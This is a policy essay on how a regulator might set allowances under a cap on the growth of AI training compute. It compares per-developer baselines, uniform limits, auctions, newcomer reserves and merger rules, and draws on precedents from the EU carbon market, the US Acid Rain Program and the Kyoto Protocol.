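Now suppose the five developers are unequal and their largest runs used 100, 70, 50, 30 and 20 units, or 270 in all. A limit 50% above the largest run lets each developer train a model using 150 units. If they all do, the total grows 178% in a year, to 750 units, and the smallest developer's run grows to 7.5 times its old size. Once everyone has reached the limit, the total can again grow by only 50% a year, unless new developers arrive.

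The best argument for giving each developer its own baseline is that it prevents this jump. The same five developers would get allowances of 150, 105, 75, 45 and 30 units, a total of 405. None could grow by more than 50%, and a regulator could set each developer's allowance from that developer's records alone. Whether the leader deserves its larger allowance is a separate moral question.

Under a limit tied to the leader, the four followers gain nothing from a slightly larger run, because a developer at 95 units would have to pass 100 to affect the limit. The leader can raise the limit, but doing so gives its rivals more room too. Suppose each unit of extra room for a rival costs the leader $300,000 in lost sales. With four rivals, the leader loses $1.2 million of the $2 million that a unit of room is worth, which leaves $800,000. One needless unit creates 1.5 units of room, so it brings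 in $1.2 million, less than it costs. But if the rivals have too few chips to use the extra room, the leader loses no sales and padding is profitable again.

Cooperation among developers is a bigger problem. Five equal developers, each with enough chips for a run of 100 units, could combine them for a single run of 500. The limit for everyone would then be 750 units instead of 150. Even a poor joint model would raise the limit, provided the regulator counted it.

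This design is appealingly simple because the regulator has to verify only one baseline number, and a newcomer faces the same limit as the leader from its first day. It suits a regulator that worries about the most powerful single model and doesn't mind if several companies build one like it.

### Uniform limits and auctions

A uniform limit of 150 units would allow the same jump to 750 in the first year, but nobody could raise the next limit by training a larger model. The regulator would have to choose that limit in some other way, such as by following a published schedule or using evidence about which models are dangerous. Setting it 50% above the largest recent run would bring back the leader's baseline.

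In an auction, the regulator sells a fixed number of allowances. Bidders get no credit for past use, and the public receives the revenue. The European Commission's *General Guidance to the allocation methodology* (2024) calls auctioning the basic principle of the EU's carbon market because it is the simplest and most efficient method and avoids windfall profits. The EU auctions 57% of its allowances. Power stations generally get none free, but factories at serious risk of losing business to countries with weaker climate rules still get many. AI developers with foreign competitors might also ask for free allowances.

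Selling 750 units at $2 million each would raise $1.5 billion, enough to pay for many auditors. But an auction controls only the total. One rich developer could buy all 750 units and train a model more than seven times as large as any before it, so the regulator would also need a ceiling on single runs. It might need a limit on purchases too, because a developer can gain by buying extra allowances just to keep them from a rival.

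Auctions work best where what buyers will pay reflects the activity's value to everyone. That is doubtful for frontier AI, since the highest bidder may be the company most confident of profits and least concerned about risk. The regulator could restrict bidding to developers that have met a safety standard.

### Benchmarks

The EU's benchmarks combine a common standard with a company's own history. A plant gets no extra allowances for polluting more per tonne of product, but it gets more if it made more tonnes in the baseline years.

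Some factories make too many different products, or change them too often, for a product benchmark. According to the European Commission, these plants instead get a standard 47.3 allowances per terajoule of heat in 2021–2025, or 42.6 per terajoule of fuel burnt if nobody can measure the heat. For emissions that come from chemical processes instead of fuel, they get allowances for 97% of their own past emissions, falling to 91% from 2028. That last method is close to giving each plant its own baseline. AI products also change quickly and vary a lot, so a regulator that looked for a product benchmark might end up giving each developer its own baseline too.

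A regulator could use a benchmark based on capability. Suppose Larkfield and a rival trained equally capable models, Larkfield with 100 units and the rival with 200. Baselines set from each developer's own usage would allow them 150 and 300 units, rewarding the rival for its inefficiency. If the regulator decided that a model of that capability should take 100 units, both would be allowed 150. Wasteful training would not raise a developer's cap, but developers would have a reason to train a stronger model before the cut-off date.

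The EU's method of basing a benchmark on the cleanest 10% of plants would not suit an industry of five AI developers, because a tenth of five is less than one company. The regulator would have to rely on a single developer's figures, and that developer could hide a better algorithm to keep the benchmark generous for itself and the others.

One feature of the EU's rules would be easier to copy. The EU withholds 20% of certain plants' free allocation if they haven't carried out recommendations from energy audits. A regulator could withhold part of a developer's allowance until the developer had acted on a safety audit, and needless training would not help the developer get it back.

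### Newcomers and the reserve

Giving each developer its own baseline shuts out newcomers, because 50% growth from zero is still zero. Even a company with a baseline of one unit would need more than 11 years to reach 100 units at 50% a year. Allocating allowances by share of past use also shuts out newcomers, since their share is zero. Under either design, a regulator would have to set aside allowances for newcomers.

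The EU keeps a reserve of this kind for new plants and has narrowed who can use it. Until 2020, a company could count as a new entrant by greatly expanding an existing plant, but now only an entirely new plant qualifies. An existing plant that missed the deadline to apply for free allowances can't qualify as a new entrant either. The European Commission's *Guidance on allocation for mergers and splits* (2019) shows that a new plant's baseline comes from its first full calendar year of operation. The plant therefore has a reason to produce more that year, though later changes in output can alter its allocation.

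If a regulator reserved 10% of 750 units for new AI developers, the five existing ones would get 135 units each instead of 150. The reserve could give three newcomers 25 units each, which is too little for a frontier model but perhaps enough for a specialised one. If their allowances then grew at the same 50% as everyone else's, they would never catch up. The regulator could let the newcomers' allowances grow faster for a few years, on a schedule that didn't depend on how much they used.

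The regulator also has to decide what happens to any units reserved for newcomers that go unclaimed. Returning them to the existing developers would give those companies a reason to keep newcomers out, for example by locking up the supply of chips. Cancelling or auctioning the units would not create that incentive.

An equal split is more generous, since a sixth developer would get 125 of the 750 units, worth $250 million at the price above. Many companies would claim to be AI developers to get that allocation, so the regulator would need an entry test. If the test were a completed run of 10 units, a company could qualify by spending $14 million on a useless model.

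### Mergers and spin-offs

Companies can also change their allowances by merging or splitting up. The table assumes five equal developers and treats the uniform limit as a yearly total for each company.

| Design | Two developers merge: combined allowance | One developer splits in two: combined allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Own baseline for total compute | 300 before, 300 after | 150 before, 150 after |
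| 750 units in equal parts | 300 before, 188 after | 150 before, 250 after |
| 750 units by shares of past use | 300 before, 300 after | 150 before, 150 after |
| Uniform limit for each company | 300 before, 150 after | 150 before, 300 after |

An equal split and a uniform company limit both reward spin-offs. Larkfield could move half its staff into a subsidiary and claim a second allowance. The EU guards against this by recognising a split only if different operators run the resulting plants, and the European Commission tells national authorities to check the structure of the corporate group. An AI regulator could treat all companies under common control as one developer. It would still have to decide, for example, whether a parent controlled a new company if it owned 40% of it, supplied its chips and bought everything it made.

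When two plants merge in the EU, officials add up their past output as if the merger had happened before the baseline period. When one splits, they divide its history between the pieces according to the equipment each receives. Either way, the total free allocation stays the same. The European Commission introduced these rules in its delegated regulation of 19 December 2018 to solve problems that had come up in practice. In its amendment of 30 January 2024, it said they could be improved and simplified further.

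Adding the baselines of merging companies works for carbon dioxide because two tonnes from one chimney do as much harm as one tonne from each of two. It could fail badly for AI. If two developers with largest runs of 100 units merge and the regulator adds their baselines, the new company may train a single model of 300 units, when each developer could have trained one of at most 150 alone. A cap on the largest run should therefore give a merged company the larger of the two baselines rather than their sum. Under a cap on total yearly compute, adding the baselines is reasonable if there is a separate ceiling on single runs.

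A company may buy a developer only for its baseline. Suppose a failing developer has stopped training but still has a baseline of 100 units. If the allowance for total compute passes to whoever buys the company, it is worth $300 million in the first year alone, even if the buyer closes the laboratory the next day. A regulator could reduce the inherited baseline if the buyer doesn't continue the developer's work, but the buyer might then keep some pointless work going to avoid the reduction.

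A factory's history can follow its equipment, but an AI developer's history isn't tied to any one asset. Companies replace their chips every few years, their most valuable researchers can leave, and anyone with a copy of a model can build on it. The simplest rule is to leave the baseline with the legal entity that ordered the training run. Researchers who left to found a rival would then start with no baseline and have to apply to the reserve.

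### Shared runs and rented chips

Suppose two developers each contribute 100 units of compute to a joint training run of 200. If each records the whole run as its own, each will be allowed 300 units the next year, twice the 150 it would have been allowed separately. Crediting each developer with only the compute it supplied removes the gain. The regulator would need to see the contract between them, since one developer could supply chips that the other paid for.

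Models built on other models raise a similar question. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that there was no agreed standard for measuring training compute when it was written. The EU's AI Act counts cumulative compute, including compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a large model as new if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and as a derivative of the original if they used less.

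Rules like these aim to stop developers from making a model look smaller than it is, but they can be too generous when used to set a baseline. A company might download a free model that took 100 units to train, fine-tune it with 31 units (3.1 × 10^25 FLOP), and claim a baseline of 131. The regulator could count only the company's own 31 units towards the baseline but all 131 towards the limit. This would close the loophole, but it would also stop the company from doing the same work again, because that work would count as 131 units against an allowance of only 47. A fairer rule would count inherited and new compute separately and apply the growth cap to the new compute.

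Cloud contracts make it hard to tell which company did the computing. The law firm Cravath (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to buy all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, even though SpaceX also develops AI models. Anthropic also accepted $40 billion in investment from Google and committed to spending $200 billion on Google's chips and cloud services over five years. In a similar deal, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, which committed to spending $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years.

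If the baseline belonged to the owner of the chips, SpaceX would keep the baseline built up by Anthropic's training, and Anthropic would lose its allowance when its lease ended. SpaceX could then charge a high price for renewal. Giving the baseline to the tenant avoids this and fits the cap's purpose of limiting what each developer trains. The owner could still rent the chips to any developer with allowance to spare. However, a tenant might pay a cloud company to carry out a training run in the cloud company's name and then hand over the model, so the regulator should assign each run to whoever controls the resulting model.

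### Does it help that there are few developers?

When there are few developers, an equal split is more rewarding to manipulate, because each developer receives a larger part of any increase it causes. But a fixed total is less rewarding to manipulate, because more of the record that each developer dilutes is its own. With growth of 50% and developers of equal size, one extra unit earns a developer the following.

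| Number of developers | Industry baseline, equal parts | Fixed total, shares of past use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 1.43 |

Lifland and colleagues assume three frontier companies in an example of how to calculate risk. With three companies and an equal split, an extra unit would bring in $1 million, still below its cost of $1.4 million. With two, it would bring in $1.5 million, so padding would be profitable.

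Those figures assume that the developers act separately. Under an equal split, if all five developers add a unit, each gains 1.5 units of allowance, the same as with its own baseline. Three of the five could also profit by padding together, since each would gain 0.9 units, worth $1.8 million. They don't need a written contract if they watch one another's data centres and expect to deal with each other for years. Shared ownership also weakens the equal split's deterrent to padding, because an investor with stakes in two developers benefits from both of their gains.

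Collusion has the opposite effect under a fixed total. The five developers that each wasted $100 million on padding would be better off if they agreed not to pad. The public would benefit too, since the agreement would save chips and electricity without changing anybody's allowance. But it would be an agreement between competitors about how much to produce, the kind of agreement antitrust law exists to prevent.

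American officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to be allowed to coordinate a slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, replied that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson, who was giving a personal opinion, thought the companies wanted barriers against new competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* records a similar reaction from the administration. Some senators were more receptive and sought to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

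Companies already face legal risk over alleged coordination. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) describes a suit that accuses the four developers of agreeing to slow AI down, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed its own panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought that guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. Another argued that a Supreme Court precedent may prevent agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller thinks that companies already have more room for joint safety work than this debate suggests.

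A growth cap imposed by law would avoid much of this risk, because developers would be obeying a rule rather than making an agreement with each other. The risk returns if the regulator asks the existing developers to work out the baseline among themselves. They would be dividing the market and deciding how much to leave for newcomers, who would have no part in the talks. The regulator should choose the formula and the size of the reserve itself, after hearing from everyone, including companies that have not yet trained a large model.

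It should also be careful about what it publishes. If it announced the total past compute use of an industry with two developers, each could subtract its own figure to find its rival's. With five developers, each would learn only the combined use of the other four, unless some of them shared their figures. A limit tied to the leader would reveal the size of the leader's largest run, because anyone could divide the limit by 1.5.

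## Who loses when allowances follow past use?

When a regulator bases allowances on past use, the most obvious losers are newcomers, who have no past use to count. A developer that deliberately limited its use before the cap also loses, as does a country whose AI industry started late. Governments still grandfather existing users more often than not.

One reason is that a company that built a plant relied on the old rules, and can say it would have built something else if it had known about the new ones. When Congress tightened US air pollution rules in 1977, it exempted existing plants. Supporters of the exemption argued that a sudden change would frustrate owners' expectations and discourage investment (Hsu 2006). An AI developer with a half-built data centre could make the same argument, though less convincingly for money it committed after lawmakers began discussing a cap.

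Grandfathering can also win over companies that might otherwise block a law, and it spares officials from working out what each company needs. The US Acid Rain Program shows how far these arguments hold.

### An early baseline with thirty exceptions

The programme gave power plants allowances to emit sulphur dioxide, one ton each. Under the U.S. Code, a plant's baseline was its average yearly fuel use from 1985 to 1987. No owner could respond to the 1990 law by burning more coal in those years. For the period from 2000, the basic formula was

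allowances = baseline fuel use × emission rate

The rate was the plant's own 1985 rate or 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat, whichever was lower.

Suppose two plants each burned enough fuel for 20 trillion units of heat a year. The dirty one emitted 4 pounds per million units, or 40,000 tons a year, and the clean one 0.6 pounds, or 6,000 tons. The formula gives the dirty plant 12,000 allowances and the clean one 6,000. The clean plant gets half as many for the same amount of fuel, but they cover all its emissions, while the dirty one has to cut its emissions by 70% or buy more allowances.

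Simple grandfathering would have treated the clean plant much worse. Joskow and Schmalensee (1998) calculated in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* that a uniform percentage cut to every plant's past emissions would have had to be 42.3%. The dirty plant would then have received about 23,000 allowances and the clean one about 3,500.

Congress added some 30 special provisions to the formula, filling eight dense pages. One helped states with more than 25% population growth between 1980 and 1988 and over 30 million kilowatts of generating capacity, and only Florida qualified. Another applied to small, old units owned by a utility with fewer than 78,000 customers, which described two units in Springfield, Missouri. Senator Quentin Burdick, who chaired the environment committee, obtained extra allowances for plants in his home state of North Dakota.

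Another clause scaled down almost all the allocations to fit a fixed total, so the exceptions mostly moved allowances from one utility to another. This cut them by 9.6%, when most people involved had expected less than 5%. Under a growth cap with individual baselines, an exception for a well-connected developer would add to total compute without reducing anyone else's allowance.

States that produced and burned high-sulphur coal received fewer allowances than they would have under plausible simpler rules, so the lobbying did not just reward the biggest polluters. Joskow and Schmalensee also simulated votes in Congress and found that the actual allocation would probably have beaten the alternatives, which supports the argument that grandfathering helps to win consent.

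The argument about administrative cost is weaker. Officials had good data on power plants, particularly for 1985, which is why the formula used that year's emission rates. But they had no systematic baseline data for factories and other industrial polluters, which the programme left out. The EPA also needed three internal teams to agree on what the 30 provisions meant.

Newcomers could buy allowances, but independent power producers worried that established utilities would refuse to sell at any price. The EPA therefore held back 2.8% of each plant's allowances for auction and returned the proceeds to the plants' owners. If a growth cap did not let developers trade allowances, a new AI developer would depend entirely on what the regulator reserved for entrants.

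### Windfall profits

Customers can lose too, because a company may charge them for allowances it received free. Power companies did this in the early years of the EU's carbon market.

Suppose a coal plant emits 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour of electricity, and an allowance for one tonne sells for €20. Each megawatt-hour uses up allowances the plant could have sold for €18, so the plant will run only if the electricity price covers that €18 as well as the fuel. When coal plants set the market price, customers pay €18 more per megawatt-hour, and the owner keeps the money because it got the allowances for free. If the government had auctioned the allowances, customers would have paid about the same, but the €18 would have gone to the public.

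Companies gain more if they can raise prices. The cement producers who said they did not pass on the carbon price often face foreign competition, unlike power stations.

Developers under a growth cap could make similar profits. If the cap made AI services scarce, prices would rise, and the developers with the largest free allowances would have the most to sell. They would gain less if customers could easily switch to older models or foreign ones.

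### Permits for industry that had closed

The Kyoto Protocol set most developed countries' emission limits relative to their 1990 emissions. It allowed Russia and Ukraine to emit an average of as much per year from 2008 to 2012 as they had in 1990. But much of the two countries' heavy industry had collapsed along with the Soviet Union, and their emissions were far below the 1990 level when the protocol was adopted in 1997.

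A country that emitted 100 units in 1990 and 65 in 2008 had 35 spare permits a year without having done anything for the climate. It could sell these permits, which critics called "hot air", to a country that wanted to emit more. Russia had so many spare permits that it lost little by giving them up in exchange for doubtful waste-gas credits.

The surplus did help win Russia's consent. After the United States rejected the protocol, the treaty could not take effect unless Russia ratified it, and a stricter limit would have made Russia less likely to do so.

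An old baseline keeps granting allowances for use that has since stopped, whatever the reason. If an AI developer did an enormous training run in 2026 and then lost most of its customers, a growth cap based on that run would leave it with more allowance than it needed. This would do little harm if the developer couldn't sell its allowance, but with trading, a rival could buy the surplus and grow faster than the cap's headline rate.

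### Why exempt plants stay open

A law can also grandfather existing plants by exempting them from a new standard, as Congress did in 1977. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, explains that this can keep old plants running, because a standard that applies only to new plants makes replacing an old one more expensive.

Suppose an old plant costs $40 million a year to run, and the cost rises by $2 million a year as it wears out. A new plant would cost $60 million a year, including construction. The owner will replace the old plant after ten years. If a new standard adds $10 million a year to the cost of the new plant only, the owner will wait 15 years.

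The delay can temporarily increase pollution. Stavins describes a study which estimated that stricter US emission standards for new cars from 1981 reduced new car sales by 2% to 5% over five years. People kept older, dirtier cars for longer, and carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher over the first four years than they would have been without the standards, though 4.5% lower by 1990.

Power plants last much longer than cars. Another study that Stavins reviews found that environmental regulation raised the age of US plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983, though it mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions. Joskow and Schmalensee report that by 1985, units that did not meet the 1971 standard for new plants produced 83% of power plants' sulphur dioxide.

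The Acid Rain Program avoided this problem by letting the owner of a closed plant keep its allowances. The owner could sell them or use them at a cleaner plant, so it had no reason to keep the old plant open just to collect them. The cement plants that made unneeded clinker, by contrast, would have lost allowances if their output had fallen too far.

If a growth cap exempted existing AI models, developers would have a reason to keep using them and to improve them in whatever ways the law allowed. This would be less clearly harmful than keeping old power plants running. New plants are usually cleaner, but a new AI model may be more dangerous than its predecessor because it is more capable. The exemption would do the most harm if the new model were safer, for example if a developer kept an easily misused model in service because its replacement would need an expensive audit.

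### A nine-to-one lead

A growth cap that sets the same rate for every country preserves the initial ratios between them. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by the research group Forethought in October, estimated that the United States had about nine times as much AI compute as China. Suppose the two countries have 900 and 100 units, and a cap lets each grow by 50% a year. After five years they would have about 6,830 and 760. The ratio would still be nine to one, but the gap would have grown from 800 units to more than 6,000.

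China would probably object to this, although this paragraph is inference and doesn't report either government's position. If China expected its chip industry to catch up, it might seek a later baseline, as developing countries did in Kigali, and the United States might want an earlier one for the same reason. Suppose the US cap began at once while China doubled its compute every year until a later baseline date. After two years China would have 400 units and the United States 2,025, a ratio of about five to one. At those rates, China would draw level after about seven and a half years.

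But these preferences would reverse if the American lead were growing, and published estimates allow for that. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives the United States about 75% of advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, or five to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts their shares of total compute at 77% and 12%, or more than six to one. In November 2026 the writer Dan Wang put the ratio at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. These estimates may not measure the same thing, so they don't establish a trend. If the lead did grow between 2024 and 2026, China would do better with the 2024 baseline.

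The two sides could also disagree about what to count. Parrack estimates that a leading US developer has only about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. China might therefore find a limit on individual developers easier to accept than one on national totals.

Parrack thinks the United States can accept slower AI research because it has so much more compute than China and could keep using that compute to run AI across the economy and the military. Anthropic has also described a favourable scenario for 2028 in which the United States has defended its compute advantage. The compute lead that makes a cap attractive to Americans gives China a reason to refuse it. The United States could start by capping its own companies. Lifland and colleagues argue that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal.

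### Six weeks of restraint

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company will use the time to improve the models' alignment and better protect them against theft. No incident caused the delay. Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

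A growth cap could make such a delay far more harmful. Suppose a developer's compute grows fivefold a year, and it falls six weeks behind that trend just before the regulator measures its baseline. The baseline and every later allowance will be about 17% lower. Under a cap of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, this sets the developer back by about five months of permitted growth, several times the length of the original delay.

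If the baseline is the largest completed run, how much a developer loses from a delay depends on luck. A six-week delay makes no difference if the run still finishes before the cut-off date or would have missed it anyway. But if the delay pushes a run three times as large as the previous record past the cut-off, the developer loses almost two and a half years of permitted growth.

The Acid Rain Program protected some owners from a similar loss. Officials could exclude plant shutdowns of at least four months from the baseline, and could adjust it after accidents that caused long outages. An owner who had chosen to burn less coal was not protected, and a six-week pause would have been too short to qualify.

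### Credit for holding back

A regulator could give developers credit for compute they chose not to use:

credited baseline = actual use + c × (planned use − actual use)

Here c is the share of the restraint that the regulator credits. If c is 0.5 and Larkfield planned to use 200 units but used only 100, its baseline becomes 150.

Larkfield can now raise its baseline by exaggerating its plans. If it claims it had planned to use 400 units, its baseline becomes 250. A needless training run costs money for chips and electricity, but inventing a plan costs almost nothing. The regulator would face the same problem as the carbon crediting schemes.

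The regulator would also have to judge why a developer had slowed down. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If any delay earned credit, a developer could describe a technical failure as caution. If only voluntary delays counted, a company that stopped after an accident would have a reason to hide it. The regulator could limit these disputes by crediting only delays that companies had announced before anyone proposed the credit, and by checking their plans against older budgets and chip reservations.

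Congress took a simpler approach to acid rain. It set aside 125,000 allowances a year, a little over 1% of the total, for "clean states" whose plants' emission rates averaged 0.8 pounds or less in the baseline period. Officials could check the rate without asking about anyone's intentions. But a low rate might reflect luck instead of restraint, because emissions were generally lowest in states that had new power plants or burned little coal.

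An early baseline can protect firms that later hold back, without a separate credit. Minnesota and New York had passed their own acid rain laws by 1990, and Joskow and Schmalensee think some plants there probably gained because Congress used their 1985 emission rates to set allowances. Similarly, if a growth cap counted only training before November 2026, Anthropic's delay would not affect its baseline. But an early date does not help a developer that held back before it, and it also protects those that shrank for reasons other than restraint, as happened under Kyoto.

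### Do the leaders want rules that protect them?

Stavins gives a reason to suspect companies that ask for regulation. Existing firms can profit from strict rules that cost newcomers more, because such rules keep competitors out. AI companies have repeatedly been accused of seeking regulation for this reason. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, among the charges against the employees' open letter of July.

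Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made the charge against Amodei in particular. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern about AI is sincere, but argues that all the proposals in Amodei's September essay would benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race. Karpf also argues that the company would revise the proposals if they got in its way. One proposal would require every company to accept embedded outside evaluators, which Anthropic had already agreed to do.

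Amodei replied in November that Anthropic had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. He admitted a real tension in the company's strategy, since leading the industry gives it more influence over safety but also speeds up AI. He also wrote that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with a federal law should not shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both positions but finds the company's record mixed, with some costly decisions in favour of safety and others against it.

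The six-week delay supports Amodei's reply, because Anthropic loses time while its rivals keep working. The charge fits a growth cap better than the waiting period Amodei has proposed, which gives no credit for past compute. Under a growth cap with individual baselines, the leading developer would receive the largest allowance every year, and no rival could lawfully overtake it while it used that allowance in full. A leader that supported such a cap could make its motives more credible by accepting a baseline date before it took the lead.
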